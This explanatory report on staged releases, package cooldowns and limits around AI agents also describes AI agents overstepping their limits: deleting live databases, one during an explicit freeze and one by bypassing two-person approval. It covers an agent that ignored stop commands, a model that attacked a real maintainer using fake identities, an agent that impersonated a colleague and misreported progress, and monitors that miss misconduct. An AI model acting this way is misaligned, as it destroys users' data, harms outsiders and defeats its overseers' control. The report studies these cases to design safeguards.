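| Time until the release stops | No stages | Stages one hour apart | Stages four hours apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
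| 90 minutes | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 2½ hours | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

If each stage lasts one hour, a fault that takes five hours to notice reaches every machine, just as it would without stages. Longer waits between stages fix this but also delay good releases. For example, the last machines may get the new version after 12 hours instead of three.

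The first stage also has to be large enough to reveal the fault. If a fault crashes one machine in 5,000, a stage of 1,000 machines has about an 18% chance of including one that crashes, compared with about 86% for a stage of 10,000. A small stage is safe only if each machine can do little harm, and Knight Capital's losses began with one server out of eight.

### Data that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike and Google both released program code in stages but not the data that the code read, and both had large outages caused by that data.

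CrowdStrike releases new versions of Falcon, the security software that runs on its customers' computers, to its own staff first and then to early adopters. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Falcon also reads small data files that describe new attack techniques, and according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these were not released in stages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty data file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. The company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

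The file contained a condition on a twenty-first value, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the mismatch to a version of Falcon released in February. Nobody had noticed because the tests and the four earlier files of this type had a wildcard in the twenty-first place. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never had to read the value.

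The validator, a program that examines each file before release, missed the error because it compared the file with a format definition that also wrongly listed 21 values. CrowdStrike lists "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" among its reasons for releasing the file.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike had returned to about 99% of its earlier level.

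A first stage would probably have revealed the fault quickly, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent Falcon a notification of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a wait after each, and lets customers choose when and where to receive them. It also corrected the validator and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. With this check, Falcon should no longer crash for this reason if another bad file gets through.

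*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report of a fault that a staged release did not reveal. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google released the code region by region, but the new part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the release.

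On 12 June, Google added a policy that mistakenly contained blank fields, and its database copied the policy worldwide within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so the service crashed in every region. Google had released the code without a feature flag, a setting that would have let it turn the feature on gradually, starting with its own projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the fault before it affected customers.

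Google had an emergency switch for the new feature. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the feature off everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first, but one of the largest, in Iowa, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Random delays between attempts would have spread the load.

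Google promised to copy such data gradually, to put changes to critical programs behind flags, and to let requests through when a policy check breaks down, which engineers call "failing open". Failing open is reasonable for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers use too much for an hour, but it would be dangerous for a check on who may read a company's files.

Configuration changes have continued to cause problems. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter used with all Gemini models disrupted the service for almost two hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Google then promised "mandatory validation checkpoints" in its releases.

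### A limit that stopped the traffic

A limit can also cause an outage. Cloudflare scores each request to a website by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model needs a file that lists the features it uses, such as traits of the request. Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. The program that reads the file had a limit of 200 features, partly to prevent excessive memory use, and about 60 were in use.

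On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection system with duplicates, pushing it past its limit of 200 features. The program reading the file could not handle this error, so it crashed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages (Cloudflare, 2025). The limit was there to prevent excessive memory use, but the crash did far more harm than the extra memory probably would have. If the program had rejected the file and kept the previous one, the bot scores would have been slightly out of date and few people would have noticed.

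An older version of the program, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a score of zero. That score meant "bot", so websites that blocked bots turned away real visitors.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. Cloudflare did not stop distributing the file until 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Part of the delay came from the pattern of errors. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so for a while some files were good and others bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, so staff suspected an attack.

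Cloudflare's staff needed almost three hours to find the cause. An automatic halt is valuable in such cases because software can restore the previous version when errors rise, even if nobody knows the cause yet. Cloudflare had this safeguard for program code but not for files like this one.

On 5 December, a second outage affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Staff had changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, which many websites use. They had good reason to hurry, but the change spread within seconds and carried a mistake to the whole network.

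Cloudflare's response was a plan called "Fail Small", which Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports as complete. Its main additions are:

- A system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors them and reverses them automatically. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly.
- If a program cannot read a new file, it keeps the last good one ("fail stale"). If there is none, the team has decided in advance whether to let traffic through or block it. The bot scorer lets it through.
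- Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and the free customers' copy gets changes first.
- Staff have backup access to 18 important services, because the outages had also disrupted the tools they needed for repairs.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages, which is plausible because it designed the measures around them. The next fault may be different, in which case the release stages and separate copies should help more than a rule against the particular coding mistake. Releasing to free customers first also puts most of the risk of a bad release on them.

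### A check that went out of date

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began with a check that was correct when the program made it and wrong by the time the program acted on it. The affected service was DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. At AWS, one program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to list, and three copies of another program put the plans into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what happened late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time:

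1. Copy A checked that its plan was newer than the current one. It was, but unusual delays then slowed A down.
2. Copy B put a much newer plan into effect.
3. A, which did not repeat its check, replaced B's plan with its own old one.
4. B deleted plans that were far out of date, including the one A had just put into effect.

The directory now had no addresses for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. The programs could not apply another plan because the current one no longer existed, so engineers had to repair the directory by hand. DynamoDB was back after almost three hours, but some other services had problems until the following afternoon.

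Ten simultaneous payments can get past a bank's daily limit for the same reason. The solution is to combine the check and the change into one step that no other program can interrupt. A hard limit would also have helped, such as a rule that no program may delete the current plan or leave the directory entry empty. AWS turned off this automation worldwide until it could fix the timing problem and add protections against incorrect plans.

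Another safeguard made the recovery harder. AWS's load balancers spread requests across servers, and a separate system tests the servers and removes any that seem broken. During the recovery, new servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment sometimes failed the tests, and the system kept removing it and putting it back. This extra work slowed the tests, which triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m.

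AWS is adding what it calls a velocity control, which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. Suppose the tests wrongly fail 60 of 100 healthy servers. Without a limit, the other 40 have to handle two and a half times their usual load and may fail too. If the system can remove at most 20, the remaining 80 each handle only a quarter more than usual. But if 60 servers have actually broken, the same limit leaves 40 broken ones in service, and half of all requests fail. Using the limit therefore means assuming that when most servers fail a test at once, the fault is more likely to be in the test than in the servers.

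The velocity control applies to load balancers, not to the DNS programs that started the outage. AWS is also improving how it slows down incoming work when a queue grows too long.

### Waiting before installing a package

Operators' honest mistakes caused these outages, but a pipeline can also bring in hostile code. Most software uses packages written by other people, which programmers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). An attacker who steals a package author's login can publish a malicious version, and anyone can install it seconds later.

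Automatic updates help attackers. GitHub's Dependabot tool proposes an update when a new version of a package appears. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which other software, rather than a person, accepted about 8% of these proposals.

A waiting period, or "cooldown", makes the tool ignore any version that has been public for less than a set time. If version 5.1 came out yesterday and the wait is three days, the tool stays with version 5.0. Meanwhile, security companies and other users may find that 5.1 is malicious, and the registry can remove it.

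Many recent attacks were short enough for this to work:

- In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for programmers, were available for four to five hours, according to *Dependency cooldowns*. In that time they stole passwords and keys from thousands of developers.
- In September 2025, an attacker tricked one author into revealing his log-in and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages with more than 2 billion downloads a week between them. They lasted about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.
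- On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a stolen account to publish versions of axios that installed software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. The community caught them within a few hours.

Even a one-day wait would have avoided all of these, and a longer one catches some slower attacks. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions.

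These counts probably make waiting look more effective than it is, because they include only discovered attacks, and quick discoveries attract attention. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Waiting a week does little against a campaign that goes unnoticed for years. GitHub acknowledges that waiting also does little against a dormant backdoor or an author who sabotages their own package.

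Companies disagree about how long the waiting period should be. GitHub made three days the default for Dependabot version updates in July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The security company Snyk uses 21 days for its automatic upgrades and does not let customers change it. Before GitHub introduced its default, Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had tried Dependabot's waiting period. Among the settings with a general delay, 64% used seven days.

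The tool must also measure the wait from the right date. For one type of package, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying code change rather than the date of release. Code written 100 days ago and released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. An upload time recorded by the registry is safer because the author does not choose it.

### The objections to waiting

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install a new package first and discover any attack. If everyone waited seven days and only victims noticed attacks, the wait would postpone the harm by a week. The usual answer is that researchers and automated scanners examine new packages without waiting for victims. The strength of this answer depends on the share of attacks they find before victims do.

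Linux distributions have long separated publication from distribution. On Debian, a new version first enters "unstable". It normally moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, and "stable" has a separate release process. Some users choose to run "unstable", so this works like a staged release with volunteers in the first stage.

Waiting also delays good versions. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a seven-day wait that blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković examined were all ordinary releases, which is normal for a limit based only on a version's age. Most of these delays do no harm, since a company can usually manage for a week without the latest version of a tool.

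*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) disputes Woodruff's description of waiting periods as free, easy and very effective, and agrees only that they are easy. When an update fixes a known security flaw, each day of waiting gives attackers another day to exploit it. Mass attacks on PHP2Shell began shortly after the patch came out, so even a three-day wait could be too long for a flaw like that.

Most tools therefore allow exceptions. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately and overrides the waiting periods in some installation tools for those updates. Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, lets a programmer set the wait to zero for a single installation. Hex, which does the same job for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has a published security warning.

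An automatic exception works only if somebody has published a warning. Suppose a company's packages receive 20 security fixes a year, and 15 come with a warning that lets the company install them at once. A seven-day wait for the other five leaves the company exposed for 35 extra days in total, compared with 15 for a three-day wait. Many of the known attacks lasted only hours, so the shorter wait probably gives up little protection.

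Attackers can also exploit these exceptions. If Hex has lifted the wait for a package with a known flaw, an attacker who takes over the author's account can publish a malicious version that users may install immediately. In the experimental version of the feature in Cargo, Rust's package manager, the programmer instead has to name the exact version to install early, and Cargo records that choice. This takes more work, but any later version still has to wait.

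## What happened when AI agents acted without verification

A deletion delay protects data only if it applies to every way of deleting the data. In April 2026, the hosting company Railway delayed deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but deletions made through its API, the interface that other programs use, took effect immediately. On 24 April, an AI agent used the API to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses.

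### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the incident the next day, while Railway was still trying to find out whether it could recover the data. He gives this sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
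2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, but the token gave access to everything in its Railway account.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
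5. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. This explanation is plausible, but a language model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action, because the model may be producing a likely story from the session record.

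On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, but PocketOS's clients had no record of bookings from the past three months. Crane spent the day helping the clients rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway did verify the request, in the sense that it checked the token. As in the Bangladesh Bank theft, the credentials were genuine and the action was wrong. These safeguards were missing:

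| Missing safeguard | What happened without it | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the target | The agent did not look up which system used the volume | Revealed that the volume held live data |
| Approval by a person | The agent acted on its own decision | Given someone a chance to refuse |
| Confirmation by the API | A valid token was enough | Forced a second step, though an agent can complete a simple one itself |
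| Narrow credential scope | The token worked across the whole account | Kept a token for staging away from the live data |
| Safe storage of the token | The agent could read the file | Left the agent without a way to send the request |
| Delay | The deletion was immediate | Left time to cancel it |
| Recent backup elsewhere | PocketOS's newest usable copy was three months old | Limited the loss to the time since the last copy |

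The first three are checks, and the rest limit what an agent can reach or how much a mistake destroys. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would probably have been enough to prevent the loss. A nightly backup stored with another company would have reduced the loss from three months of bookings to at most one day's, however long it took anyone to notice.

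### Where the two accounts differ

Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the token and the immediate deletion, but not about how Railway's tokens work. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab says customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token happened to have the widest scope available. He concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

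A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion if the volume belonged to the live environment. But the restrictions Abdelwahab describes for workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live volume, which was Crane's complaint.

Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane believed that deleting the volume had deleted them too, and he quoted the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the website. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, in case a data centre fails.

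Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway apparently used the offsite backups, though Abdelwahab does not say so outright. The backups prevented a permanent loss but not a weekend of disruption. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so he had to plan as if it were not.

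Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays backup deletions. It is reconsidering how it presents the choice of token. Crane had asked for more, including tokens that permit only certain actions, a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, and published recovery times.

### Other losses, and what limited them

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder, although he had told it to freeze all changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's report that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze". The agent told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered it.

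Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a live site in 2026 while using Claude Code to update a new website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on his new laptop, which meant the automation treated the real system as duplicates that were safe to delete. The automation deleted the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev eventually restored the data with help from AWS support. He blamed himself for letting the agent both make and carry out the changes, which removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

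Nobody stopped the agent in time in the PocketOS, Lemkin and Grigorev incidents, and the data was recovered because a usable copy survived. Wang and colleagues describe a case with a worse outcome, in which a Google agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted everything on a drive partition. The command it used skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

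An agent can also get past a safeguard by inheriting a person's permissions. In December 2025, while fixing a bug, Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve such changes. Nolan reports that Amazon attributes the outage to "user error". Both explanations can be true, since somebody gave the agent that access, but they suggest different fixes.

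### How often users could intervene

Nine seconds is too short for a person to read, understand and stop a command. To find out how common such problems are among reported failures, Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases. Their broad definition of "agent" includes chatbots and driver-assistance software. They sorted the incidents into 12 overlapping kinds of failure and recorded how much each system did on its own. The system had high autonomy in 242 incidents, meaning it acted by itself between points of human involvement, while a person took part in each step in the other 453.

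Four kinds of failure concern the user's ability to limit, stop or reverse an action:

| Failure | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The user tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could properly undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |

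The second row, which includes PocketOS, covers 22% of the high-autonomy incidents but only 1% of the others. Some of this difference follows from the definition of high autonomy, because an agent that does more between points of human involvement gives people fewer chances to interrupt it.

Having time to react helps only if the operator can stop the agent. A director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. She repeatedly sent commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Her commands travelled through the same channel as her other instructions, so they worked only if the agent followed them, whereas shutting down the program worked regardless of what the agent did.

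### When a summary drops the prohibition

Lemkin's agent ignored a prohibition he had given it. An agent can also lose a prohibition during a long task. Long tasks produce more text than a language model can process at once, so the software around the model replaces the older text with a summary, which may keep the goal but omit what the agent must not do.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, used a simulated workplace to test what agents do when a summary leaves out a prohibition. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live program, but its instructions prohibited it from carrying out the change and told it to wait for the release owner if a test failed. The test always failed, and a tool for making the change then became available. One model used the tool when the summary left out the prohibition, but asked the release owner for permission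 when the summary included it.

The researchers ran 1,200 trials with five models and six kinds of task. They varied whether the agent still had the prohibition, whether it could carry out the prohibited action, and whether the task was urgent. They counted a violation only if the action took effect, so merely planning it did not count. The table shows the share of trials with a violation, from 300 trials in each cell:

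| | Prohibited action impossible | Prohibited action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still had the prohibition | 0% | 9.3% |
| Summary left it out | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are true by design, since an agent cannot use a tool that does not exist. They are still the most useful result for anyone who builds agents, because they show that a hard limit works regardless of what the agent remembers. Urgency had a smaller effect, raising violations from 49% to 61% in trials where the prohibition was missing and the action was possible.

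In ten further kinds of task, all urgent, agents without the prohibition took the prohibited action in 62% of 250 trials, with rates from 30% to 92% depending on the model. Agents with the prohibition never did so in another 250 trials. The researchers then tested whether summarising was itself harmful. In the four kinds of task with the most violations, agents took the prohibited action in 87% of trials when the summary omitted the prohibition and in none when the summary included it. The 87% is on the high side because of this choice of tasks.

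The experiment shows that a missing prohibition can cause violations, but it doesn't measure how often real summaries omit one, because the researchers removed it on purpose. The evidence is mixed on whether agents obey a prohibition they can see. In the ten later tasks they never broke it, which is encouraging, though with 250 trials the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In the six earlier tasks, they broke it 9.3% of the time when they could.

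### The AISI test

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

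AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the exercise, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

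AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it described the behaviour as sustained and new and acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled it. Some agents had also received faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible within its limits, though others misbehaved with correct instructions. When AISI disclosed the incident in August, Anthropic called for a broader conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) described its model's use of fake identities as "a severe form of dishonesty".

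Human caution and security monitoring limited the damage. The maintainer reviewed the code before accepting it, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alarm. AISI wrote that in several cases the outcome had rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

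AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. No comparable barrier separated the agents from the internet. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandbox. Given that and the missing safeguards, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". The institute is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. In a later post, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

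### Why an instruction is neither a check nor a limit

AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, which raises the question of whether a clear instruction would have been enough.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses, so that nothing Mythos 5 did could reach the internet, and edited the summary from which it resumed work. They first added 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

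The instruction helped a great deal, but 12% is still a high rate for an attack on a stranger. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 4% and 30%. A developer would normally put such a rule in the main instructions, not in a summary, and it might work better there.

When asked directly, the model often answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. When it did not try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Newer Anthropic models tried in at most 1% of runs, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so they may be less safe than this rate suggests.

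A rule in a prompt is not a preventive check on its own, because the same agent finds the facts, decides whether the rule applies and carries out the action. If the agent has misunderstood the situation, it will probably misapply the rule too, which is a common-cause failure. If PocketOS had told its agent never to delete live data, but the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, it would have seen no conflict with the rule.

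In its explanation to Crane, the agent quoted one of its rules, which prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and the deletion was not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover it. A person would understand the rule's intention, and the agent claimed afterwards that it did too. But Railway's API had no access to the rule, so it could not have enforced it.

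An instruction is not a limit either, because it doesn't reduce the harm once the agent disregards it. In the loss formula, it lowers the number of attempts but doesn't change the miss rate or the cap. If an instruction prevents 88 of 100 attempts to delete a database and no other control stops the rest, the company still loses 12 databases. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a prohibition in a prompt as "a request the agent weighs against others".

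Instructions are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add, and they prevented most violations in both experiments. But a company should not count them as its check or its limit when it works out what it could lose.

### What public reports cannot show

Public reports of the deletions cannot show that agents often destroy data, or that one company's agents are worse than another's, because they rarely include the number of sessions that ended without trouble. If one agent appears in ten reports after a million sessions and another appears in one report after 10,000, the second has ten times the rate of reported incidents per session, despite appearing in fewer reports.

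Wang and colleagues also warn that their databases probably contain too many severe cases, consumer products and stories from English-language media, and few failures that companies caught internally. Their search also missed some incidents. When they examined 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230, or a quarter of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

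Selective reporting makes safeguards especially hard to judge. If Railway had restored the volume within minutes on Friday afternoon, Crane would have had much less reason to write about the incident. Cases where a delay or rollback worked therefore tend to go unreported, which makes safeguards look less effective than they are. A company that has permanently lost its customers' data may also prefer to keep quiet, which would bias the record the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

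The incidents cover 2016 to 2026, and most of those with high autonomy are recent. The systems also became more capable during those years, and people used them for different work, so autonomy alone may not explain the differences found in comparisons over time.

Companies that run agents have better data because they can search their own records. After four other incidents, in which a misconfigured test had given its models access to the internet, Anthropic scanned a large set of past sessions for signs of such access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million sessions that the scan had flagged and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. This rate is not comparable with AISI's far higher rate of 10 in 122, because AISI's set-up was unusually permissive. The review can also miss incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have overlooked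 Mythos 5's conduct in one of the four, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

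## Limits placed around AI agents

In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, no agent took a prohibited action when it had no tool for that action, even if the prohibition was missing from its summary. Developers should likewise enforce every limit on an agent somewhere the agent cannot change it.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes an agent as a language model coupled with a harness, the software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The model does not define which actions it may take, so the harness is an obvious place for limits. But an agent may still be able to change a limit set outside the model. Suppose a developer wants an agent to spend at most $50 on cloud computers. She could put the figure in the agent's instructions, in a settings file on the agent's machine, or in her account with the cloud company. The agent may disregard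 the instruction, and it can edit the file if it has write permission. It cannot change the account setting unless it has a credential that allows this.

An agent can also get around a limit through another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks a second agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. The developer therefore has to consider everything the agent can reach, including other agents.

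Developers usually combine several limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) arranges them as nested layers, from a sandbox around the agent's program to a cap on its budget.

### Sandboxes, files and networks

A sandbox restricts which files and other resources a program can use. The operating system usually enforces it, so the restrictions also apply to any script the agent writes and runs. By default, Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, lets commands change files only in the current project folder. Their network traffic must pass through a separate program that allows connections only to approved sites.

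The file and network restrictions depend on each other. An agent with free access to the network could send out any private file it can read, and an agent with free access to files might change the settings that restrict its network access.

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI also used a sandbox when it launched in April 2025. Its "full-auto" mode ran commands without asking, but with the network switched off and changes confined to the working folder. Huang and Zhou say the sandbox made this mode possible by guaranteeing "bounded damage".

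A sandbox protects only what is outside it. The agent can still delete the project it is working on, so the user needs a copy elsewhere. The agent can also do harm through a site that the network rules permit. If a company allows its agent to contact its hosting provider, the sandbox will let through a request to delete the live database as well as routine requests.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

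An agent's credentials determine what it can do on other companies' systems, which a sandbox around the agent cannot control. Their scope can matter even when the task is harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An ordinary chat account would have let it ask the question but probably not rename users.

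A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it has at most 15 minutes to use it. A short lifetime does little against the agent's own mistakes, because the token has to work while the agent is working, and a mistake can take as little time as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Keeping the credential away from the agent is safer still. A separate program can hold it, check each request and add the credential only to permitted ones. Some payment companies similarly give an agent a token that can charge a customer's card without revealing the card details.

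Even narrow credentials can be dangerous in combination. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at IBM that could use both a sales database and Google Search, and so could have leaked confidential sales data into search queries. Its developer told the researchers that the agent would never use the two together.

For agents that delegate work, Reid and colleagues recommend giving each helper agent only the permissions its task requires and checking its authority again at every sensitive action. When someone shuts down the main agent, the helpers should stop too. Otherwise they may keep working with valid credentials and without supervision.

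### Rate and budget caps

Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses each tool and how many resources it uses in total, but admit that these limits are difficult to set. They work best against an agent that is stuck. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Each agent searched for it for more than eight hours over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A limit of one hour per task would have ended the search much sooner.

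A budget does not stop an agent from taking one destructive action, such as deleting a database, which may use almost none of it. It also does not limit total spending if each helper the agent creates receives a new budget. If an agent with a $100 cap creates ten helpers with the same cap, the helpers can spend $1,000 in total. Requiring the agent to divide its own $100 among them keeps the total at $100.

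### Changes staged for review

With staged changes, the agent prepares its work on a copy, and a person or a separate program applies it to the live system. For example, an agent can propose a change to a program or leave an email in the drafts folder. Mistakes stay in the copy unless the person or program applies them. This works only if the agent has no credential for applying the change itself.

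The reviewer can still miss a mistake, especially when there is a lot to read. If an agent proposes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review properly, the reviewer needs ten hours a day. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the agents or adding reviewers when the work exceeds that limit. They also suggest planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

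### One purchase from request to settlement

An agent that can spend money needs limits that shops and banks will recognise. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. A mandate specifies the scope of the purchase, its limits, the permitted conditions and the identity of whoever is acting, according to the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026).

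Suppose a mother asks an agent to buy a bicycle helmet for her son. She wants to spend at most $60, at either of two shops, by 6 p.m. on Friday. A purchase under such a mandate could go as follows:

1. The agent turns her request into a mandate. She reads it and signs it on her phone. Any later change to the text would make the signature invalid.
2. The agent compares helmets. It should keep to the mandate, but nothing outside the agent enforces this yet.
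3. The agent picks a $52 helmet, and the shop returns a final offer that includes delivery and tax.
4. Software outside the agent compares the offer with the mandate. If they do not match, it refuses the purchase or sends it back to the agent.
5. The bank that issued her card applies its usual checks, such as whether she has enough credit and whether the payment looks fraudulent.
6. The card network settles the payment with the shop's bank.

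The fourth step contains the checks that are specific to the agent:

| Term of the mandate | What the software compares | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The user's authority | Her signature, and the identity of the agent | Somebody has altered the mandate |
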